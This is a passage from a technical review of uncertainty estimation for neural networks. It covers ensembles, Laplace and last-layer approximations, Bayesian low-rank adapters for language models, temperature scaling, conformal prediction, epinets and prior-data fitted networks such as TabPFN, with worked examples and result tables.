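where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers. Five members need 1.01 million numbers instead of five million.

The saving reduces diversity among the members. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members of a BatchEnsemble compute almost the same function and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. During training, all the members push the shared weights in the same direction, which overwhelms the small individual adjustments.

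Snapshot ensembles instead save training time by raising and lowering the learning rate during a single run and keeping a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. The copies usually stay near one solution, and a comparison by Fort and colleagues suggests that this makes their predictions less varied. Networks from one training run disagreed less than half as much on images of house numbers as networks from separate starts. Snapshot ensembles also do not reduce prediction time.

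Other designs share the early layers and split into separate branches later. Splitting later saves computation but makes the members more alike.

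## Bayesian treatment of only part of a network

A developer without the resources to train an ensemble can train a single network in the ordinary way, then compute a posterior for a small part of it, or a posterior of a very simple shape for the whole network. This may be the only feasible Bayesian option for a large pretrained model, because it does not require repeating the original training.

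### The Laplace approximation

The oldest method of this kind is the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which MacKay used in 1992. It needs only those weights and about one more pass over the training data, so it works even on a network that someone else trained. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the modern version, which has four steps.

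1. Train the network with weight decay. The result, $\hat w$, is a peak of the posterior.
2. Estimate how sharply the loss curves there. The slope of the loss is zero at the peak, so nearby

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

3. Read the curvature as a Gaussian. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-L(w))$, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian density, here with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a small variance, and flat directions a large one.
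4. Treat the network as linear in its weights near $\hat w$. The output is then also Gaussian, and its variance follows from the formula given earlier, with the gradient written as a row $J(x)$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

The exact second derivatives of a network can be negative in some directions, which would imply negative variances. Most software therefore uses the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which cannot be negative. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $1/\lambda$, it is

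$$H = \lambda I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} J(x_n)^\top J(x_n)$$

The two-weight network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ makes a good test, because its true posterior is known. With the same prior (variance 1) and data (a product of 1, give or take 0.01) as before, training ends at almost exactly $(1, 1)$, where $J(1) = (1, 1)$. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}10{,}001 & 10{,}000\\ 10{,}000 & 10{,}001\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{20{,}001}\begin{pmatrix}10{,}001 & -10{,}000\\ -10{,}000 & 10{,}001\end{pmatrix}$$

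Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.48 in the true posterior around this peak. But the output variance is $2/20{,}001$, or about 0.0001, which gives the correct output standard deviation of 0.01.

If one draws weights from this Gaussian and runs the real network instead of the linear version, the average output falls to 0.5 and its standard deviation rises to 0.71. This happens because the Gaussian stretches along the straight line $w_1+w_2=2$, while the settings that fit the data lie on the curve $w_2=1/w_1$. For example, a draw of (1.7, 0.3) gives 0.51 in the real network and 1 in the linear one. Immer and colleagues, whose work Daxberger and colleagues follow, recommend the linear version because the Gauss–Newton matrix is already based on it.

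For a yes-or-no classification, a standard approximation divides the network's score by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the score, before converting it to a probability. A score of 4 then gives a probability of 98% if the variance is zero and 86% if it is 10. The division changes the confidence but never the preferred label.

### What the affordable versions discard

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a million weights, it has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. People who use the method on large networks therefore discard most of the matrix.

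The diagonal version keeps only the million entries that describe each weight alone, so it discards every correlation, as mean-field inference does. In the two-weight network, it gives each weight a variance of 0.0001 and the output a variance of 0.0002, twice the correct value. Daxberger and colleagues found that the diagonal version performed significantly worse than the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues used it when they found that cooling had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation.

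The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately and writes its block of the matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and the two factors together have two million. According to *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), the factoring is exact for a single training example. With more examples, it replaces an average of products with a product of averages. For one weight and two examples with squared inputs of 1 and 9 and squared gradients of 9 and 1, the true curvature is $1\times9+9\times1=18$, but the factored one is $2\times5\times5=50$, which makes the weight look nearly three times as certain as it is.

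The factored version also ignores correlations between layers. Each layer of the two-weight network has a single weight, so the output variance is again 0.0002. Ignoring these correlations helps make the method usable on networks of practical size. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights.

### Only the last layer

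Another way to shrink the matrix is to keep every layer but the last at its trained values. The earlier layers then turn an input into a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$, and the output is a linear function of them. For regression with Gaussian noise, the loss is exactly quadratic in the remaining weights, so the Laplace approximation gives their exact posterior for those features:

$$\Sigma = \Big(\lambda I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y] = \sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

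Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, and all 100 training examples have features (1, 0). A new input with the same features gets an epistemic variance of $1/101$, about 0.01. An input with features (0, 1), which no training example has, gets a variance of 1.

*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) refines the formula by giving each training example its own estimated noise, so that noisy examples count for less. With 128 features, the covariance took about 7 milliseconds to compute after 0.56 seconds of training.

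Daxberger and colleagues made the last-layer Laplace approximation, with Kronecker factors, the default in their software. They found that it usually beat a Laplace approximation over all the weights, which tended to underfit. They also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on several sets of unfamiliar images, using the same detection score as the HMC study.

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Detection score |
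|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 |

The Laplace method reduced the network's overconfidence but barely improved its ability to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It added negligible computation, whereas the ensemble and mean-field inference took two to five times as long as one ordinary network.

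Results from October 2026 are more favourable. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, trained last layers on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of large pretrained image networks. Their method updates a Gaussian over the last layer's weights batch by batch with explicit formulas. After each batch it adds a little variance $q$ to every weight, so that the uncertainty never shrinks to zero. It then divides the class scores for an input by

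$$s(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 + \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}$$

They compared it with an ordinary last layer adjusted by temperature scaling, which rescales the layer's confidence by a single number fitted on held-out data, and with a last layer trained by variational inference. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

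| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary, rescaled | Variational last layer | Marković and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The variational last layer did little to improve ordinary predictions. On five further image tasks with the largest network, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the ordinary layer's, and its log predictive density was never better. Marković and colleagues' method beat both layers on all five tasks with that network, but its results with the smallest one were mixed. Dividing all of an image's scores by the same $s(x)$ cannot change its predicted label, so the gains in accuracy came from better average weights, not from the uncertainty. Better average weights may also explain part of the improvement in detection. The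 added variance also departs from Bayes' rule for a fixed last layer, since it amounts to assuming that the correct weights drift.

When Marković and colleagues used the method to train the whole network on ImageNet, it matched the ordinary method's final accuracy and probability scores after 8.7 hours, half the time the ordinary method took.

### How few random weights are enough

Subnetwork inference picks a subset of weights from anywhere in the network and gives them a full, unfactored covariance matrix. For 30,000 weights, the matrix takes up about 3.6 gigabytes. The two-weight network shows why this can work. Fixing $w_2$ at 1 and treating only $w_1$ as uncertain gives the correct output variance, $1/10{,}001$, while treating both weights as uncertain and ignoring their correlation gives a less accurate result.

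Sharma and colleagues proved a stronger result: a network with a handful of random biases can represent essentially any predictive distribution. The proof starts from the fact that one can write a random outcome as a fixed function of the input and some independent noise. For example, if an outcome has an exponential distribution with mean $x$, then

$$y = -x\log\big(1-\Phi(\varepsilon)\big)$$

has that distribution when $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian number and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, including this one. It only has to receive $\varepsilon$, which the random bias of one hidden unit can supply.

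The theorem assumes that the function that turns noise into outcomes is continuous and that the inputs come from a bounded range. The proof covers networks with at least as many random numbers as outputs. The noise must enter before the last layer, and enough non-random units must carry the input forward intact. A layer in which every weight is random can fail this last condition, because its noise may destroy information about the input.

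A random last layer on its own is not enough for regression, because Gaussian weights on fixed features always give a Gaussian prediction, which cannot have two peaks or a long tail on one side. The theorem adds little for classification, because a network with no random weights can already output any class probabilities. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the resulting distribution will match the Bayesian average over all the weights. It does remove one argument for making every weight random, namely that the network would otherwise not be flexible enough.

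Sharma and colleagues then compared partly and fully random networks using four approximation methods and eight datasets. On a small regression problem, HMC over the first hidden layer alone gave similar error bars to HMC over all the weights, in about a seventh of the time. On standard regression datasets, sampling more weights helped at first and then made no difference. When the test data came from a gap in the training data, sampling too many weights made the predictions worse. With a Laplace approximation on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a network with only its first and last layers random slightly outperformed a fully random network, which had 900 times as many random weights.

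Their largest test used mean-field inference on a wide 28-layer image classifier.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log predictive density | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | −0.187 | 79.33% | −0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | −0.214 | 77.68% | −0.944 |
| First layer | 95.70% | −0.187 | 79.49% | −0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.60% | −0.189 | 78.92% | −0.933 |
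| Last layer and last block | 95.59% | −0.168 | 79.00% | −0.834 |

Every partly random network did better than the fully random one, but the fully random one did worse than an ordinarily trained network. Only the network with a random last block had a clearly better log predictive density than the ordinary one. The best choice of layers also differed between approximation methods, so a developer has to find it by trial.

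### Low-rank adapters in language models

Developers often adapt a large language model to a task by freezing it and training small added matrices, called low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter has 65,536, since $A$ is 8 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 8. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero so that training begins from the unchanged model.

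A posterior over the adapters alone covers far fewer parameters than one over the whole model, but it still has to be approximated. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) fits a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to trained adapters. One factor is 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix, so the method stores the larger factor only in compressed form. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method also requires computing gradients through the model for every prediction.

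Variational methods learn the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead. *BLoB* (2024) gives every entry of $A$ its own mean and standard deviation, which adds 32,768 standard deviations to the adapter above. ScalaBL (2025) puts a random vector of only eight numbers between $B$ and $A$. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to trained adapters and searches for the largest noise level that keeps accuracy within a set tolerance.

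Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods on open Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They argue that earlier tests were too easy to reveal much. On one popular set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian method could do little except adjust the model's confidence. On another set of science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with the leading Bayesian adapters at every model size.

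The Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage when labelled data were scarce. On a commonsense reasoning task with small training sets, they gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference vanished as the sets grew. In another experiment, a model had to match a plotted curve to its equation. Training started with ten labelled examples and added ten more in each round, selected using the model's uncertainty. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had better log predictive densities than ordinary fine-tuning. ScalaBL did especially well, though Samplawski is one of its developers.

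Fine-tuning took only 5 to 20 minutes, but the sampling methods ran the entire model ten times for each prediction. The Laplace method avoids these repeated runs, but its memory use grew far faster with model size than any other method's. For someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier, Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and rescaling the model's confidence.

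### Sampling one layer of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, directly sampled the weights of part of a language model. They froze all but the final layer of Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, and trained the remaining 218 million on science textbooks. They ran ten small-batch SGHMC chains in parallel and kept the last sample from each.

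In the test, the model had to supply the missing last word of each of 100 scientific statements. It then did the same with the statements in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The detection score measures how well the model's uncertainty separates the two sets. Lower loss is better.

| Model | Detection from total uncertainty | Detection from epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
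| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| One chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Detection rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40. This means the model gave the correct word about 18% less probability on average. The ordinary loss varied by 0.14 between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

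The single chain scored 0.17, far worse than guessing, which means that its samples disagreed more about the English statements than about the Samoan ones. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed near one peak of the posterior, where all the samples were nearly alike.

Sommer and Rügamer cite this experiment as evidence that sampling scales to language models. The modest resources it needed support them, since training took about 16 hours on a single A100 GPU and ten copies of the final layer add only about a quarter to the model's storage. But the experiment compared the sampled model with one ordinarily fine-tuned model, not with an ensemble of ten, which might have detected Samoan as well. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, Duffield and colleagues found that removing the sampler's noise, which turns the chains into an ordinary ensemble, made predictions worse, but they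 did not repeat this check on Llama 3.

### Mistakes in the frozen part

Critics object that all these methods treat the frozen weights as certain. A last-layer variance depends on the input only through the features $\phi(x)$, so if the earlier layers map a fox to the same features as a dog, both get the same uncertainty. Adapters have a similar limit. If only $A$ is random, the uncertainty covers only eight of the 4,096 dimensions of a layer's output, even if the pretrained model is wrong in others.

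Kim and colleagues tested the objection on artificial regression data. They compared prediction intervals with and without the last-layer variance, sized to cover 90% of outcomes on data like the training data. Then they tried two kinds of unfamiliar input, one whose features looked unusual and one whose features looked ordinary.

| Test inputs | Share of variance from the last-layer posterior | Width compared with intervals that lack it | Coverage without it | Coverage with it |
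|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 5% | 0.98 | 90% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, unusual features | 72% | 2.51 | 19% | 39% |
| Unfamiliar, ordinary features | 18% | 1.04 | 41% | 43% |

The last-layer posterior had a large effect when the features were unusual, although the intervals still missed most outcomes. It had almost no effect when the features looked ordinary. This case is constructed, but it isolates the mechanism that critics describe. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar pattern in real classifiers. Brosse and colleagues found that dropout in the last layer improved on ordinary probabilities but gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of a deep ensemble. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes a related weakness in ensembles of last layers that share jointly trained earlier layers. The members of such an ensemble can converge on the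 same function.

More data can make the problem worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows. Suppose a feature hardly varies in training, with an average square of 0.01, and the prior and noise variances are 1. The posterior variance of its weight is $1/(1+0.01n)$, which is 0.5 after 100 examples and about 0.0001 after a million. An unusual value of that feature then barely increases the predictive variance. The variance that Marković and colleagues add prevents this shrinkage.

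How much the objection matters in practice depends on the quality of the features. With the largest DINOv3 network, Marković and colleagues' last layer misclassified fewer than one in a hundred house numbers as CIFAR-10 images. But when they went on to train the whole network on ImageNet, its score for detecting artistic renderings of the same objects as unfamiliar peaked partway through training. The score then fell by 0.073 with their method and by 0.059 with ordinary training, while accuracy held steady or improved.

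## Uncertainty estimates that need no posterior over weights

A distribution over weights is meant to give predictions sensible probabilities, but developers can pursue that goal directly. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction check a trained network against held-out examples and use no prior. Epistemic neural networks and prior-data fitted networks aim for Bayesian predictions without computing a posterior over the weights.

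### Temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "cat" scores 4 and "dog" scores 0, the predicted probability of "cat" is 98.2% at temperature $T=1$ and 88.1% at $T=2$. The developer keeps the weights fixed and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training.

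The temperature in temperature scaling differs from the posterior temperature. Temperature scaling adjusts the output of one trained network and never changes the predicted label, whereas the posterior temperature reweights the networks being averaged and so can change the label. Ordinary networks also usually need an output temperature above 1, which lowers their confidence, while a cold posterior, with a temperature below 1, raises it.

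In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) linked this overconfidence to long training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images got worse. They also compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling, which replaces temperature scaling's single number with a full matrix acting on the scores.

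| Network and data | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling | After matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | did not converge |
| Text classifier, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and it overfitted when Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 validation images. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which they fitted in a fraction of a second.

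Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the held-out loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search for the best temperature cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that preserves every predicted label. The fit fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because the best temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction fully confident. Requiring $T \ge 1$ prevents this.

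None of these results guarantees calibration on data from another source, and temperature scaling cannot flag an unfamiliar input. Suppose the network gives a fox the scores 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". At $T=2$ it reports an 88.1% chance of a dog, as it would for a dog with those scores. In a two-class problem, scaling never changes which of two images gets more confidence, so it leaves the detection score from the earlier experiments unchanged. With more classes the order can change, but the temperature is fitted without unfamiliar images. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling fell behind ensembles as they corrupted the test images more heavily. On familiar data, the comparison with Bayesian adapters suggested that it is hard to improve on temperature scaling with as little computation.

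### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, or an interval for a continuous quantity, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The version people use with neural networks has four steps.

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the network did, such as one minus the probability of the correct label.
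3. Sort the scores. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

With 999 calibration examples and a 90% target, $k=1{,}000\times0.9=900$, so the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.97 for "cat" gets {cat}.

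The proof starts by ranking the new photograph's score, computed for its true label, together with the 999 others. If the thousand examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the thousand ranks. The set misses the true label only if the new score ranks in the top 100, which has a probability of 10%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

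The argument holds even if the network is poor or the likelihood is wrong. A network that guessed at random would still reach 90% coverage, by listing about nine labels out of ten. In the earlier example where the model assumed a noise of 0.1 and the real noise was 1, a nominal 95% Bayesian interval for a new observation would cover about 16% of outcomes. Conformal prediction would cover 95%, because it sets the interval's width from the real errors on held-out data. Generalised Bayes also drops the likelihood, but it keeps a distribution over weights and does not guarantee coverage.

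The computation takes one pass over the calibration examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a "full" version that needs no held-out data. It adds the new input to the training data with each candidate label in turn and recomputes all the scores. For a neural network, that would normally mean retraining each time, or 100,000 training runs for 10,000 images and ten classes. Both versions need enough examples. With eight examples and a 90% target, $k$ is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every label.

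Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. It holds for independent draws from a single source, but not for photographs from a new camera or for next year's patients if the disease is changing. If 30% of the new scores exceed the cutoff, coverage falls to 70%, and the drop is not visible in the sets themselves.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. Averaging over calibration sets matters little here, since with 999 examples the coverage for a particular calibration set typically lies within about a percentage point of 90%. Averaging over inputs matters more, because coverage can be much lower for some inputs than for others. If 80% of the photographs are sharp and their prediction sets cover 95% of the true labels, while the sets for the blurred 20% cover only 70%, the overall coverage is still 90%.

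*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a theorem that no method can guarantee coverage for each input separately without degenerate prediction sets, such as sets that contain every possible outcome. With continuous inputs, no calibration example matches the new input exactly, so the data cannot rule out that labels behave differently there. Developers can instead calibrate separately for groups they name in advance, such as sharp and blurred photographs, if each group has enough examples.

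Conformal prediction works on top of any model, including a Bayesian network. The posterior can then help make the prediction sets small for easy inputs and large for hard ones, while the held-out data determine the coverage.

### Why one prediction at a time is not enough

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction deal with one input at a time, which hides the difference between noise and ignorance. For example, a fair coin and a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 both have a 50% chance of landing heads on a single flip.

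| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on both of two tosses | 25% | 33% |
| Heads on all of ten tosses | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Heads on the tenth toss, after nine heads | 50% | 91% |

Both models predict 50% for a single toss, so they score the same on single tosses. They can be distinguished by scoring the joint prediction, which is the probability a model gives to a whole sequence. Averaged over coins of unknown bias, the loss on ten tosses is 6.93 for the model that treats every coin as fair and 5.85 for the model that allows for the bias.

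The difference affects decisions, because someone who may toss the coin a few times before betting should do so only if the bias is unknown. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, proved that a model can have nearly the lowest possible loss on single predictions and still lead to choices no better than random ones. A model with a low enough joint loss leads to nearly optimal choices in any decision problem of the kind they define.

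### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a second input besides $x$, a random index $z$ that says nothing about the image. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$, its joint prediction is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,z)\Big]$$

where the same $z$ applies to all the inputs. If the output does not change with $z$, the labels are independent, as with the fair coin. If it does change, the label of one input carries information about the others. A Bayesian network fits this description, with $z$ selecting a sample of the weights, and so does a deep ensemble, with $z$ selecting a member. Osband and colleagues proved that the reverse fails: some epistemic networks do not correspond to any distribution over the weights of the network they extend.

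Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one that someone has already trained:

$$f(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{large network}}+\underbrace{\sigma_L(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{small, trained}}+\underbrace{\sigma_P(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{small, fixed}}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for features from inside the large network. Training draws random values of $z$ and minimises the ordinary loss for single predictions.

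The fixed part plays the role of the prior. Suppose that for some $z$ it adds 2 to the "cat" scores of both a training image and an unfamiliar image. Training teaches the other small network to subtract 2 from the training image's score, but nothing in training makes it do the same for the unfamiliar one. The outputs for different $z$ therefore agree near the training data and vary elsewhere. The correction to deep ensembles by He and colleagues uses the same technique. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure, which also adds noise to the labels, converges to the exact posterior as the index gets longer. They have no such guarantee for deep networks.

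The large network runs once per image, and only the small parts run again for each $z$. On ImageNet, with an index of 30 numbers, a ResNet with an epinet had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50 networks and fewer weights than two of those networks. On synthetic classification problems, it also gave better joint predictions than mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout, with less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that epinets gave better joint predictions than ensembles on shifted data.

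Single predictions hardly improved, so an epinet offers little to someone who needs one label at a time. The joint test also favours models that treat their uncertainty as resolvable. Randomly chosen images reveal little about one another, so Osband and colleagues scored batches that repeat a few images. A benchmark image nearly always has the same label each time it appears, so a model scores better if it expects the repeats to share a label.

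The method suits problems that require choosing several things together. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epistemic networks to pick batches of molecules, and stresses that the loss reduces uncertainty only near the training data, so good joint predictions depend on the fixed functions. The method can fail for the same reason, because the amount of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends on the scale and design of a random function that the developer chose. If the epinet receives only the large network's features, it also shares the weakness of Bayesian last layers on unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of familiar ones. The ImageNet version partly avoids this by feeding the raw image to some of its fixed functions.

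### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns to carry out Bayesian prediction. It takes an entire training set and a new input, and outputs a distribution over the new label. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues trained one in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021).

1. Draw a task from the prior. For a Bayesian neural network, this means drawing random weights $w$ from $p(w)$.
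2. Draw random inputs and run them through that network to get labels.
3. Hide some of the labels, give the rest to the PFN, and adjust the PFN to raise the probability of the hidden ones.
4. Repeat with new tasks, millions of times if necessary.

For a real dataset, the PFN needs no further training. It reads the data and answers in a single pass.

The coin of unknown bias shows why this yields the Bayesian answer. Draw many coins, toss each three times and hide the third toss. Among the coins that began with two heads, three quarters give heads again. The PFN sees only the two heads, so it gets the lowest average loss by predicting 75%, which is exactly the posterior predictive probability. Someone who estimated the bias from the two tosses alone would predict 100%. For any prior, the training loss works out as

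$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

where $q$ is the PFN's prediction and $p$ the posterior predictive distribution under the prior. The constant does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when the two agree. The integral over $w$ never needs computing, because drawing fresh weights for every synthetic dataset does the averaging.

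Training a PFN requires only drawing datasets from the prior, whereas HMC and variational inference need formulas for densities. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* that a PFN can therefore average over network architectures as easily as over weights. The prior in effect covers functions, so someone who wants smooth or periodic functions need only write a program that generates them.

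PFNs usually predict each new label separately, but a user can build a joint prediction by adding a possible label to the data and running the PFN again. For two heads with the coin of unknown bias, this gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, as in the table. This requires extra passes through the PFN.

### PFNs against Bayesian networks

Müller and colleagues tested PFNs on synthetic datasets of 100 points labelled by small random networks. The PFN matched the No-U-Turn Sampler's predictions about 10,000 times faster and those of Blundell and colleagues' mean-field method about 1,000 times faster. These speedups exclude the PFN's training, which happens once for each prior. On 20 real tabular datasets with 30 labelled examples each, the PFN had a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.089 for a mean-field Bayesian network. The PFN took 13 seconds in total, while the Bayesian network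 took 12 hours, including tuning.

Comparing a method with a mean-field Bayesian network shows little about how it compares with the exact posterior, but mean-field is still a common choice. The Bayesian networks in *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, use a mean-field Gaussian and 100 weight samples. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, trained a PFN on datasets labelled by random networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. As a stronger reference, they ran 24 Markov chains on each test dataset. The chains predicted only slightly better than the PFN, and the gap was widest for dataset sizes that were rare in the PFN's training.

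Independently trained PFNs, which compute Bayesian predictions for another network, also disagreed with one another, even with more training data and larger models. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore tried Bayesian averaging over the PFN's own weights. The simplest alternative to a weight posterior again worked best. Averaging several separately trained PFNs consistently improved predictions, while sampling with pSMILE and variational learning with IVON added little.

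### Size limits and the latest results

TabPFN, a family of PFNs for tabular data, has made the approach popular. Its prior consists of random causal graphs, in which each column depends on others through random functions and noise. The range of tables it can handle has grown quickly.

| Model | Year | Training rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
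| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000, or 100,000 | 200, or 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

These limits are soft. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes its figures as the range in which the model led the benchmarks, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review from outside the company, lists 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5.

According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September release ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, the main benchmark for tables, and first of 52 on ScoringBench, which scores whole predicted distributions. A PFN is therefore the strongest general method for many of the small tabular problems on which sampling most clearly beat ensembles, although the benchmarks did not compare PFNs with sampling directly. Tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still led on tables with more than 100,000 rows, on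 forecasts of later data, and on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. When Prior Labs left out the large tables, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on later data and new groups.

Beyond 128,000 rows, doubling the number of rows quadruples the time needed to process the training data. Once the data are processed, a prediction takes well under a second.

PFNs do not replace Bayesian training of an image classifier. For tables that include images, Prior Labs runs each image through a frozen image network and compresses the result to 30 numbers. The PFN's uncertainty then covers only the step from those numbers to the label, much like that of a Bayesian last layer.

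### When the synthetic data are wrong

A PFN's predictions are limited by its prior. If every coin in training had a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the correct prediction under that prior never gives heads more than a 60% chance, even after a thousand heads in a row. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in treatment effect estimates, which the prior implicit in the synthetic data can bias.

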